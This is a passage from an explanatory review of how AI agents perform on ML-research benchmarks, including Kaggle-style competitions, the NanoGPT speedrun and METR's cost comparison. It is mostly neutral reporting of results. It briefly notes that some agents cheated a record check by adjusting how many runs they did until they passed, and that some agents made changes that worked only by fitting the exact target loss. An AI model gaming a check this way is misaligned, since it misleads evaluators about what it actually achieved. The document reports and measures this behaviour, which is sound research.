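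Another seven competitions have known faults that don't involve leaks. In three of them, the top human score is barely better than the median, so medals depend on tiny differences. The other four have errors in their files, such as missing columns or molecules, and AIRA-dojo's agent won no medals in them. OpenAI has postponed the repairs to keep existing scores comparable. It plans to make them in a second version of the benchmark and to archive the current leaderboard.

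*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results for a subset of 30 competitions, most of medium complexity. CobraAgent won medals in 78.9% of attempts within 24 hours. The paper's own agent, also called AIRA2, won medals in 72.2% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, or 76.7% when it had 72 hours. It had eight GPUs, whereas the benchmark's standard setup has one. AIRA2 did better than CobraAgent on two other measures. After 24 hours it had beaten an average of 81.5% of the human field, compared with CobraAgent's 72.7%, and it won gold in 41% of attempts, compared with 17%.

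### Old competitions and public solutions

A medal is also a greater achievement in some years than in others. Toledo and colleagues ran their agent with o3 about 20 times on each of the 75 competitions and published the medal rate for each. The agent won a medal in at least 90% of runs on 11 competitions and in no runs on 31.

The agent won medals in 38.5% of runs on the 58 competitions from before 2022, but in only 7.9% on the 17 from 2022 or later. The newer competitions tend to be harder, but that doesn't explain the whole gap. Among high-complexity competitions alone, the medal rate was 40% on the eight older ones and below 1% on the seven newer ones.

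Agents have an advantage in old competitions because they can download today's pretrained models and adapt them in an afternoon. A team that entered in 2013 had nothing comparable, so an agent may need little more than knowledge of newer methods to beat that team.

Material about old competitions has also had longer to spread across the internet. Winners often post explanations of what worked, and a model may have learned from them in training. To test for this contamination, Chan and colleagues estimated how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition's pages, and found no link between familiarity and GPT-4o's scores. They also rewrote all 75 descriptions to make the competitions hard to recognise. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5% with the originals.

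These tests are reassuring about GPT-4o, but they don't cover the models that produced the 2026 scores. The benchmark's plagiarism check compares an agent's code with public notebooks, so it can't detect an agent that has memorized a winning approach and writes new code for it. This is a particular problem for measuring strategy, because the agent will seem to have chosen well even though it didn't have to compare approaches.

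### Changing the search procedure

Several experiments have varied parts of the agent to find out which matter. Toledo and colleagues, most of them at Meta, divided an agent into a search policy, which selects the earlier solution to work on, and a set of operators, which are the prompts that make the model draft, repair, improve or combine solutions. AIDE's search policy is greedy, meaning it always selects the solution with the best score so far.

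They first kept AIDE's operators and replaced its policy with either Monte Carlo tree search, which sometimes returns to less promising solutions in case they lead to better ones, or evolutionary search, which keeps a population of solutions and combines pairs of them. Neither helped on the 22 low-complexity competitions, nor did changing how much the tree search explored. Similarly, Zou and colleagues found that a simple greedy agent nearly matched the best tree search on other research tasks.

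They then rewrote the operators to prompt the model for simple ideas first and complex ones later, and to encourage longer reasoning. When the model drafts or improves a solution, they show it only closely related earlier attempts so that it will try something different. With DeepSeek R1 and the same greedy policy, the medal rate rose from 39.8% to 45.5%. Adding Monte Carlo tree search raised it to 47%.

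The prompts therefore mattered more than the search algorithm. The new prompts changed both execution and strategy, so this result is not clear evidence about either. Asking for varied ideas affects what the agent tries, and longer reasoning could improve the ideas, the code or both.

The computing environment had a larger effect than either change. AIDE with o1-preview scored 35.2% on these competitions in the original tests and 45.9% when Toledo and colleagues ran it on their own system. They attribute the increase to their more reliable software. Their GPU, an Nvidia H200, was also much more powerful than the A10 used in the original tests.

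Agents also lost medals by submitting the wrong solution. They choose which one to submit by their own validation scores, which are an imperfect guide to test scores. Choosing the solution with the best test score from each finished search would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. When the researchers extended the runs to 90 hours, validation scores kept rising, but the medal rate of their best agent peaked at about 53% and then fell. They concluded that the agents were overfitting, which means adapting to peculiarities of the validation data that don't carry over to the test data.

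Hambardzumyan and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the earlier one, revisited that conclusion. In the earlier setup, each program split the data its own way and reported its own score, so a lucky split or a bug could make a poor solution look excellent. AIRA2 instead scores every solution on the same hidden data. The researchers then removed parts of the system one at a time. The table shows the average percentage of human entrants that each version beat on the 30-competition subset, using Gemini 3 Pro and eight GPUs.

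| Version of AIRA2 | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Model limited to fixed, single-step operators | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| Every solution started from scratch | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Agents reported their own scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

Agents that reported their own scores did not improve when given two extra days. With consistent scoring, agents using the same model kept improving. Selecting the final solution on fresh data made little difference, which suggests that noisy measurement had caused most of the earlier decline.

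Agents in earlier studies may therefore have stopped improving after a day because they couldn't tell which of their ideas worked, rather than because they had run out of ideas. But setting up a reliable evaluation is part of a researcher's job, and in AIRA2 people did that part. The result identifies the agents' weakness more precisely, but it doesn't show that they can overcome it themselves.

The row for single-step operators is the most direct evidence on who supplies the strategy. In the full system, the model decides within each attempt whether to explore the data, run a small test or read the logs. In the restricted version, it has to write a whole program in response to a fixed prompt. Letting the model choose its own steps added 5.5 points after three hours but only 2.3 after 72, so with enough time the human-designed loop made up for most of what the model lost under the restriction.

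Building on earlier solutions helped more with time. After 72 hours, the full system was almost 11 points ahead of the version that started every solution from scratch. Here too, people wrote the rule that selects which solutions to develop. Replacing Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro in the full system raised the 24-hour result from 71.8 to 81.5, so the choice of model still mattered a good deal.

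### Varying the range of ideas

Audran-Reiss and colleagues, also mostly at Meta, asked whether agents do better when their first ideas are more varied. They analysed about 11,000 runs by six models in two types of scaffold. For each run, they looked at which types of machine-learning model the agent planned to train in its first five drafts.

The measure of variety was Shannon entropy, which is higher when an agent spreads its choices over more types. Using four types equally often gives an entropy of 2 bits, and using eight gives 3 bits. Across the runs, higher entropy correlated with more medals (r = 0.57). This correlation alone is weak evidence that variety helps agents win medals, because the stronger models formed one cluster and the weaker models another. Stronger models might have more varied ideas but win more medals because they write better code.

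The researchers tested one model, DeepSeek R1, on the 22 low-complexity competitions. They removed the prompts that encouraged variety and asked the agent for similar ideas instead. The share of tasks on which its five drafts covered no more than two types rose from about 40% to 70%. The medal rate fell from 45.5% to 38.6% with greedy search and from 47.0% to 38.6% with Monte Carlo tree search.

Variety helps, partly because it gives agents other options when they fail to execute an idea. About half of the lost medals came from two competitions on converting written text into its spoken form. The agents that had to propose similar ideas kept trying to use the same language model, T5, and their programs kept running out of time. The other agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had different ideas to fall back on.

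A wider range of ideas thus helped the agents compensate for weak programming. This benefit should shrink as agents get better at making their first choice work. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect variety to remain valuable because it also helps an agent explore more of the possible solutions. Their experiment can't test this, since one model both proposed the ideas and wrote the code. They suggest giving the two jobs to separate models.

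### Separating the proposer from the implementer

*Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system named MLE-Ideator. An implementer works on the competition and can ask for help when its progress stalls. A second model, the ideator, then reads the history of the attempt and replies with an assessment, one next step and a reason for that step.

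The test covered 51 competitions of low and medium complexity, with one hour for each. The score runs from 0 for the worst human entrant to 100 for the best, so it is not comparable with a medal rate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 50.6 alone and 58.5 when a second copy of the model acted as ideator. Since both copies had the same abilities, the improvement came from making advice a separate step.

The researchers also used Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, in each role. The results allow a rough comparison of how much each role matters:

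| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet implements | Qwen3-8B implements |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposes | 58.5 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3-8B proposes | 53.2 | 25.2 |

On these tasks, with these two models, replacing the weaker proposer with the stronger one adds 3 to 5 points, while replacing the weaker implementer adds about 30. Not all of that difference is due to execution, because the implementer also supplies some of the strategy. It chooses the first approach by itself and decides when to ask for advice. A one-hour limit also leaves little time for a good plan to improve the result.

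Another test, on the 22 low-complexity competitions, replaced real advice with fixed messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 69.7 alone and 80.1 when a copy of itself supplied ideas. It scored 75.0 when every request for advice got only an instruction to keep improving the solution. That instruction contained no ideas, yet it produced about half of the total gain, which Zhang and colleagues call a slight improvement while stressing the value of specific ideas. It probably worked by stopping the agent from finishing too early, a problem Starace and colleagues also found with o1.

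Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to propose better ideas, using reinforcement learning on 1,000 situations from ten competitions outside the test set. An idea earned a reward if the implementer's next program scored higher. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as implementer, the trained ideator raised the average from 53.2 to 58.4, about the same as with the much larger Claude as ideator.

After training, Qwen3-8B's share of ideas that involved feature engineering, or constructing more informative inputs from the raw data, rose from 13% to 21%, while hyperparameter tuning stayed at about 7%. Training at modest scale can therefore teach a small model at least part of the skill of choosing what to try next. However, the reward covers only one step, so a plan that needs several unsuccessful experiments before it works would receive no reward.

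## The NanoGPT speedrun as a record of human progress

Most of the NanoGPT speedrun's dated records build on the one before, so researchers can start an agent from any record and compare its progress with what people did next. A Kaggle leaderboard, by contrast, ranks finished entries but shows little of how the best teams developed them.

By this measure, agents have improved a lot. In 2025 the best agents recovered less than half of the human speedups, even with pseudocode for each change. In August 2026 Claude Fable 5, working without internet access, closed about four fifths of the gap to the human record in one branch of the contest. It used methods similar to published ones, and none of the 18 models in that study came up with a fundamentally new method.

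### The timed contest and the optimizer track

The contest grew out of a program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set up in early 2024 to train the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The program took the equivalent of 45 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs to reach a loss of 3.28 on web text outside the training set. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, or piece of a word. A loss of 3.28 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 27. Contestants can change almost anything in the training program as long as it reaches that loss on the same hardware.

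According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, contributors had cut the record to three minutes by January 2025. The record stayed near that time until July, then fell to two minutes and 20 seconds within three months. In late October 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reported cutting the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 by giving the model hints based on n-grams, or short sequences of tokens.

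A separate optimizer track counts training steps instead of seconds, so a slower method wins if it needs fewer steps. The model and data are fixed, and contestants can change only the optimizer, the starting weights, and settings such as the learning rate and its schedule. Bakouch (2026), in *the era of (auto) research*, considers this track closer to research because the aim is to find the best method rather than the fastest program. Most entries start from Muon, an optimizer that adjusts each update so that no single direction in a weight matrix dominates. Contestants invented Muon for the timed speedrun, and the developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2, later adopted it.

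The records are useful for testing agents partly because people have some idea of the work behind them. METR interviewed two contributors who set 25 of the 82 records up to April 2026. They spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and once an idea worked, finishing it was usually quick. One tried about 30 ideas over three days and found one that worked, a new attention mechanism that cut the time by 3.1%. Another record took 25 hours, including about 20 looking for a hypothesis. For these two contributors, the contest was mainly a test of strategy, although one small record took a couple of days of almost nothing but tuning.

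The speedrun's history is limited as evidence. It leaves out failed attempts, so nobody can calculate from it how often people or agents succeed. Much of it is public, so a model may have learned the answers in training. A trick that helps a very small model may also do nothing for a large one.

### How deep the ideas go

In April 2026, METR used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to help classify the 77 records set by then. Together they had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup. METR's four levels measure how non-obvious an idea is:

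- A shallow change applies a library or adjusts a setting, such as upgrading to a newer version of PyTorch.
- A moderate change adapts something in a way that takes expertise, such as increasing the batch size in three phases.
- A deep change is a new idea or an unexpected transfer from another field. One example stores information about pairs of neighbouring tokens and adds it at every layer.
- A breakthrough is new research that others adopt widely, such as Muon.

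Shallow and moderate changes together produced a 21-fold speedup, while deeper changes contributed a factor of only about 1.5. One record saved 30% largely by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released PyTorch tool. A human or AI contestant can therefore make a lot of progress without deep ideas, at least while there are still known techniques to apply.

METR also recorded where each idea came from. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, Muon, compared with a third of the later ones. Agents that start from a recent record therefore face a harder problem than the early contributors did, because people have already used most of the obvious ideas to borrow.

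Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. Hiverge improved communication between GPUs and the gating of some connections in the model, and Locus merged several operations into one kernel. Station raised the minimum learning rate and began training on shorter sequences. It also found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months. Aster rewrote kernels to use memory better. *Aster* (2026) reports that this took eight iterations and reduced the record from 96.8 seconds to 95.2. It also reports gains of 1.3% from Hiverge and 0.9% from Locus.

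METR rated all four contributions shallow or moderate and classed none as an invention. This is weak evidence that agents have shallower ideas than people. If a third of recent records are inventions, four records chosen at random would include no inventions about 20% of the time. It is also unknown how much the human partners guided the agents, or how many attempts failed.

An agent system has since set another record, cutting the time from 79.7 seconds to 77.5 in June 2026, according to BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results*. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the system, which proposes ideas, tests them and uses the results to choose the next experiment, with many lines of research running at once.

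### Reproducing records from hints

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, by Zhao, Magka, Jiang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, turns the first 21 records into 19 tasks, leaving out one record that came only from a PyTorch upgrade. In each task, an agent gets the code of one record and tries to match the next. It may also get hints in the form of pseudocode for the change, a prose description, a short paper about it, or a combination of these.

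The score is the fraction of the human speedup that the agent recovers:

FSR = (t<sub>start</sub> − t<sub>agent</sub>) / (t<sub>start</sub> − t<sub>next</sub>)

The starting program thus scores 0 and the next human record 1, and an agent that makes the program slower gets a negative score.

The researchers tested four models in five scaffolds and ran each combination of task, scaffold and hint three times. The table shows the average percentage recovered, from the worst scaffold to the best.

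| Hint | o3-mini | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | under 20 | under 20 | under 20 | under 20 |
| Pseudocode | 40–43 | 7–20 | 13–23 | 5–18 |
| Prose description | 16–26 | 6–10 | 9–19 | 3–14 |
| Short paper | 12–25 | 9–20 | 15–24 | 6–34 |
| All three | 24–46 | 24–41 | 14–26 | 10–31 |

Even when pseudocode gave it the approach, the best model missed more than half of the speedup. Most of that shortfall must be a failure of execution, though the agent still had to choose some settings. o3-mini also did much better with pseudocode than with prose, which suggests that it had trouble turning a description into a program.

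Giving a model a good idea could even lower its score. R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, probably because it attempted complex changes and broke the code. Without a hint, it often left the program almost unchanged, which did not lower its score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes produced large speedups, but more and more of its programs crashed as the search went on. Gemini 2.5 Pro's code crashed less often but usually failed to implement the faster method. On the record that required FlexAttention, R1 and o3-mini both did slightly worse when given its documentation.

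The researchers also made o3-mini build on its own work. With all three hints, it recovered about 60% of the first speedup. On the second task, it recovered only about 20% when it started from its own code, compared with 60% when it started from the human code. By the third task, it recovered nothing. Small faults in its programs apparently made each later change harder. A benchmark that provides clean starting code for every task would miss this problem.

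Like PaperBench's execution scores, these results contradict the early view that agents were already good at execution. However, these results apply to models from around the beginning of 2025.

### Five months of progress without hints

How much progress an agent makes without hints depends heavily on where it starts, because early reductions in training time are much easier than later ones. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a search procedure using Claude Opus 4.5 reduced the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. The best human record in December 2025 was under 2.1 minutes. The agent saved almost half as many minutes as people had, but it made training only 1.8 times as fast as the baseline, compared with 17 times for the human record.

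*NanoGPT-Bench*, which the AI company Intology released in May 2026, compares agents with five months of human progress on the speedrun. Intology tested Codex, Claude Code and Autoresearch, which together recovered 9.3% of that progress. The agents had about 2.7 days on eight H100 GPUs and no internet access, according to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*.

The agents spent most of their computing time on tuning and rarely tried new algorithms. Claude Code and Autoresearch considered algorithmic changes more often than Codex did but still tended not to implement them. This preference for safer experiments may reflect poor strategy, or it may have been a reasonable choice for agents that expected their more ambitious code to fail. Testing the second explanation would require giving the agents working code for the ideas they had passed over.

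### Agents that could read human submissions

Prime Intellect, a company that provides computing power and trains AI models, has run two large studies on the optimizer track. In the earlier one, *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 worked for two weeks in May. They completed about 10,000 training runs using around 14,000 GPU hours. Claude reached the target loss in 2,930 steps and Codex in 2,950, both fewer than the human record of 2,990.

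Prime Intellect's own account largely supports the objection that the agents in these runs copied their gains from human submissions. Both agents could read the contest's past records and the pull requests in which people submit new code. Claude's final program included Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that a contestant had published during the study. Claude found it only because the researchers had to restart the agent, which then checked for new submissions. The last round of the study began after the human record had overtaken both agents, which then built on the newer human methods to get ahead again.

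The agents' own contribution was therefore mostly the 60-step reduction from 2,990 to 2,930. About 20 of those steps came from removing parts of the program that no longer helped and retuning the rest. This work was useful, but it mostly involved selecting and adjusting other people's ideas.

The researchers also tested the agents' originality by requiring every idea in one round to pass a novelty check before the agent could try it. The agents produced plenty of ideas, but none improved on the baseline.

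Other problems concerned how the agents judged and ordered their experiments:

- When they tried a new optimizer, they didn't always adjust the learning rate first, so they may have rejected good methods because of bad settings.
- Codex stopped some runs before the learning rate had finished falling, although a method's advantage may appear only at the end.
- They kept adding components and rarely checked whether the older ones still helped.
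- Codex tested two very similar variants of Muon about 74 hours apart, apparently without noticing the connection.

Claude also kept stopping to ask for instructions and spent about 22 hours of the first round idle. Codex worked almost without a break but could spend hours on the same few settings. The researchers intervened around 100 times, mostly to check on progress, and supplied some of the persistence that a long attempt needs. In one important intervention, they told the agents to keep improving on each new record rather than settle for beating the original target.

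### Eighteen models without internet access

For the August study, Prime Intellect removed internet access, partly because the researchers suspected that existing submissions had narrowed the agents' search in May. They tested 18 models in 153 runs, each on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. The agents started with a program that needed 3,290 steps. They were told that better methods existed but had to find them on their own. If an agent got stuck, the software repeated the instruction to continue.

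To claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times from fixed random seeds, which set the starting weights and other random elements of training. The average loss had to be below 3.27859 rather than 3.28, so that luck would produce a false record only about once in a thousand tries. In earlier experiments, some agents had cheated by adjusting the number of runs until they passed the test.

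For its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model, compared them after about 24 hours and continued only the most promising one. The table gives the results for selected models.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of gap closed | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
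| Kimi K3, in Prime Agent | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 days |
| Kimi K3, in Kimi Code | 3,135 | 2,974 | 45.8% | 5.1 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 days |

The gap runs from the starting program's 3,290 steps to the best human submission's 2,600, which the contest had not yet accepted. Fable 5's share is

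(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 564 / 690 = 81.7%.

This may slightly understate Fable 5's result. The contest had accepted the starting program at 3,250 steps, and Prime Intellect's stricter test added 40 steps. If the human submission also needed 40 more steps to pass that test, Fable 5's share would be 564 / 650, or about 87%.

Fable 5's lead over Opus 5 is less certain than it appears from the final scores. After 24 hours they were 35 steps apart, while two runs of the same model typically differed by 54. Fable 5 then ran three times as long. The gap between the top models and the weakest is much larger than the variation between runs, and Prime Intellect found the same two models ahead whether it compared models by time, number of experiments or text produced.

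Fable 5 saved 280 steps on the first day and another 284 over the rest of the run. Its progress slowed a great deal but continued, whereas o1's nearly stopped after an hour on PaperBench. This is some of the best evidence that newer agents can make use of a long attempt, although it comes from one selected run.

### What the stronger models did differently

Almost all the models found the same winning ideas, and they differed mainly in how they tested them. In some cases, bad execution led directly to bad strategy. Weaker models often rejected a whole family of methods after one disappointing run, or treated a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice gave up on a useful way of rescaling updates because of its own bugs.

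Stronger models were more careful with uncertain results. They repeated borderline experiments on three seeds and used all eight only when an improvement seemed likely to be real. In 62 of roughly 100 runs, the agent measured the noise instead of accepting the estimate in the instructions, which was slightly too high. In 42 runs, the agent also worked out that two tests of the same program differ much less on the same seed than on different seeds. Comparing two methods on a shared seed therefore removes most of the random variation and can reveal smaller gains with the same amount of compute.

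They also revisited old conclusions, since whether a change helps can depend on what else in the program has changed. Opus 5 got a new record by returning to a setting it had already tuned. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms behind its previous record after a new one made them unnecessary. When Fable 5 could no longer find improvements one at a time, it tried pairs of changes that were each harmful alone but useful together. One late retest saved it 31 steps. Such rechecking was largely missing in May.

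Some agents tested ideas in small simulations to avoid training runs that needed a lot of compute. To test whether Muon's method of balancing updates was too approximate, Kimi K3 calculated more accurate coefficients for it. They looked almost perfect in the simulation, but in a real training run they raised the loss from 3.28684 to 3.28895, so Kimi K3 rejected them. According to *Prime Agent* (2026), models test ideas this way more often in Prime Intellect's own scaffold, which keeps a programming session open between steps. Kimi K3 wrote a function for running screening experiments in that scaffold, but not in its maker's. The difference between scaffolds in the final records was small compared with the noise.

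Most of these skills are strategic, so the August results don't support a general claim that agents execute well but plan badly. The best models of 2026 changed their plans often and for good reasons.

None of the agents produced a fundamentally new method. This surprised Prime Intellect, which couldn't tell whether it reflected a limit of the models or of the contest. The optimizer track may reward carefully combining existing methods so well that agents have little reason to try something unfamiliar. The agents' lack of internet access doesn't prove that they rediscovered the ideas independently, because they could still remember papers and perhaps earlier submissions from training. The charge of copying from live submissions applies only to the May study.

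### Why 9.3% and 81.7% are not comparable

Intology's 9.3% in May and Prime Intellect's 81.7% in August measure different things, so they don't show a ninefold improvement in three months. Intology compared agents with a five-month stretch of human progress, while Prime Intellect measured progress from a tuned starting program toward the latest submission on the much newer optimizer track. Fable 5 also had about three times as long as Intology's agents, and its score comes from the most promising of several runs.

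The choice of model matters just as much. In Prime Intellect's own study, GPT-5.5 closed only 8.1% of the gap, close to Intology's figure, although its run lasted little more than a day. Neither study allowed internet access, so access to earlier records doesn't explain the difference. In the May runs, by contrast, the agents started from or could read much of the latest human work.

Results for the same model can also differ greatly between tracks. Opus 4.8 closed 39.4% of the gap on the optimizer track by cutting the number of steps about 8%. When METR ran it on the timed contest, it made the program only about 1.5% faster. People had already set 78 records with that program, so there was less left to improve.

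### How much an agent's progress is worth

METR's timed runs were part of an attempt to compare agents and people by cost. In July 2026, METR proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the person only below that budget.

The measure assumes that agents' progress slows faster than people's as spending rises. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, argues that for most tasks, agents either cost less than a person or can't do the task at all. Agents solve the tasks within their reach at low cost and then get stuck, while people cost more at first but can keep finding improvements.

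To estimate the cost of human labor, METR asked its two interviewees about six records, which had taken about 142 hours and produced a combined improvement of 9.8%, or 14 hours for each 1%. A language model's estimates for all the records, adjusted upward because they were too low for those six, gave about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

METR let six models spend up to $10,000 each over five days to speed up a program that took 85.56 seconds. It then reran the apparent improvements more than 40 times to remove lucky results, and found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no real progress. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300, and Opus 4.8 had the highest. At $3,300, a person would be expected to achieve an improvement of about 1.3%, and Opus 4.8 had achieved the same. Spending more on the agent brought little further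 improvement.

These estimates depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The cost comparison is biased in both directions. The human cost leaves out earlier research that contributors relied on and some of the time spent thinking and talking about ideas, so agents may be better value than they appear. The agents' costs include GPU time, which made up 70% to 90% of most totals and which METR thinks the agents used inefficiently. However, the contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and would have rejected others that worked just by fitting the exact target loss.

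The maintainer described most of the changes as fiddling with knobs. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly combinations of a few settings. It also identified slow data loading from its logs and rewrote the data-loading code, which the maintainer thought was the best idea of all. Agents could sometimes find a deeper problem, but they spent most of their budget on tuning.

METR also tried starting agents from a record set in November 2024, but did not count the results as evidence because Opus 4.7 had openly applied later improvements that it remembered, and GPT-5.5 had made very similar ones. None of the models showed knowledge of records set after the newer starting point, so the main results are probably free of this kind of contamination. The main results do not cover Fable 5 or the other models that did best in August.

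A horizon is also hard to estimate if human progress comes in rare jumps. METR regarded the speedrun as suitable because no record between January 2025 and April 2026 had reduced the time by more than 8%. Brunborg's n-gram method later reduced it by 83% in one step, more than all the other improvements since the start of 2025 combined. A fixed price of $2,500 for each 1% improvement may describe an ordinary week's work on the contest fairly well, but it doesn't account for the small chance of an idea like Brunborg's.

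## What step-by-step records of runs show

To find out where runs go wrong, researchers need a score for every version an agent produced, including the failed attempts that are missing from the speedrun's history. Li and colleagues collected such records for 756 runs by seven models. The models nearly always produced working code. They differed more in how soon they reached good solutions and in how they responded when a change made a solution worse.

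These results seem to support the early view that agents are better at execution than at strategy. But the study measures strategy only indirectly and does not compare agents with people. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does make that comparison, using records from seven Kaggle competitions. Its two agents changed direction much less or much more often than human entrants and almost never returned to an approach they had dropped. However, both agents ran on the same small model.

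### The tasks and their scoring

Li and colleagues used the 36 AutoLab tasks, the same set on which Zheng and colleagues studied early stopping. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gathered the tasks for *AutoLab* from senior researchers and engineers, who drew on problems from their own work. Seven tasks involve developing models, such as choosing training data for a language model. Four involve speeding up code written in CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming GPUs. Fifteen involve speeding up other software, such as sorting or encryption, and ten are puzzles. Much of the benchmark therefore tests optimization in general rather than machine-learning research.

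Each task starts with a program that works but leaves a lot of room for improvement. A human-written reference solution, which the agent never sees, sets the scale. On tasks about speed, the score is

score = ½ × log(t<sub>start</sub> / t<sub>agent</sub>) / log(t<sub>start</sub> / t<sub>reference</sub>),

with a maximum of 1. In one task, the starting program takes 750 milliseconds and the reference takes 100. Claude Opus 4.6 got the time down to 18 milliseconds, which earns about 0.93. An agent that only matched the reference would get 0.5. On the model-development tasks, however, the scale is linear and matching the reference earns 1.

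Li and colleagues ran every model three times on each task, using Claude Code as the scaffold for all of them. They told the agents to save a version of their code at every iteration, keep a journal and use the full time limit.

### Three scores for three stages

Li and colleagues calculate a score for each stage of the research loop by fixed rules, without asking a language model to judge.

Solution framing measures how high the score climbed and how soon. For each saved version, the researchers take the best score reached so far. They average these values separately over versions 1 to 5, 6 to 10 and 11 to 20, and then take the mean of the three averages:

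framing = (B<sub>1–5</sub> + B<sub>6–10</sub> + B<sub>11–20</sub>) / 3.

If a run has fewer than 20 versions, its last best score fills the remaining places.

Execution measures whether each change produced a working program. A version that doesn't run, or gives wrong results on a task that checks for them, scores 0. A working version scores 1 if no builds failed on the way to it, 0.85 after one failure, 0.70 after two, 0.60 after three and 0.50 after four or more. The execution score is the average over all the agent's versions.

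Feedback control has two parts. Retention is the final score divided by the highest score in the run. Recovery applies whenever the score drops by more than 0.01 from one version to the next:

recovery = (share of the loss regained / number of versions it took) × discount.

The discount falls from 1 towards 0.5 if the agent tested many extra candidates between versions. The feedback score is the mean of retention and average recovery, or retention alone if the score never dropped.

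Suppose the starting program scores 0 and an agent then saves five versions that score 0.4, 0.6, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. All five work, but the second had one failed build.

- For framing, the best scores over the first five places are 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, which average 0.44. The other two averages are 0.6, so the framing score is (0.44 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3, or about 0.55.
- The execution score is (1 + 0.85 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.97.
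- For feedback control, retention is 1 because the run ended at its peak. The agent regained the whole loss but took two versions to do so, which gives a recovery of 0.5 and a feedback score of 0.75.

An agent that stopped after its second version would have the same final and framing scores, but its feedback score would be 1 because it had no setback to recover from.

The three scores are on different scales, so a framing score of 0.55 next to an execution score of 0.97 doesn't prove that framing is the weaker skill. An agent can get 1 for execution by saving working programs that achieve very little. Even an agent that earned full marks with its first version would get only 0.93 for framing, because the first average includes the starting program's score of 0.

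The measure of framing also depends partly on execution, because the researchers infer the quality of a direction from the scores it led to. A good idea implemented poorly therefore looks like a bad one. If an agent chose a clever algorithm but wrote a slow version of it, the program would get full credit for execution and little for framing.

### How the models differed

Across the seven models, execution ranged from 0.880 to 0.967, framing from 0.473 to 0.612 and feedback control from 0.772 to 0.928. The table shows four of the models.

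| | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | LongCat-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average final score | 0.739 | 0.663 | 0.652 | 0.572 |
| Best of three runs | 0.790 | 0.772 | 0.750 | 0.674 |
| Framing | 0.612 | 0.555 | 0.555 | 0.478 |
| Execution | 0.967 | 0.958 | 0.889 | 0.888 |
| Feedback control | 0.920 | 0.858 | 0.920 | 0.928 |
| Scored versions per run | 11.6 | 10.1 | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| Average recovery after a drop | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

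GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar final scores and the same framing score, but GPT-5.5 did better on execution and Gemini did better on feedback control. Gemini's advantage is probably weak evidence that it used feedback better. It produced only two or three scored versions per run, so its score had few chances to drop. When its score did drop, it recovered less well than GPT-5.5. LongCat-2.0 had the highest feedback score for much the same reason, and Li and colleagues warn that short runs can get high feedback scores without showing any ability to recover.

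The weak points also varied by type of task. CUDA tasks had the lowest scores of the four categories for framing (0.370) and execution (0.850), but a high score for feedback control (0.924). Model-development tasks had the highest score for execution (0.985) and the lowest for feedback control (0.743). Li and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty in CUDA is finding and implementing faster code, while in model development it is keeping the gains already made.

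Differences in scoring may explain part of this contrast. An agent that matches the human solution gets half marks on a CUDA task and full marks on a model-development task, which lowers framing scores for CUDA. Results in model development are also noisier. One task has 100 test problems and a scale that runs from 20% to 65% accuracy, so one more wrong answer lowers the score by about 0.022 (0.01 / 0.45), enough to count as a setback.

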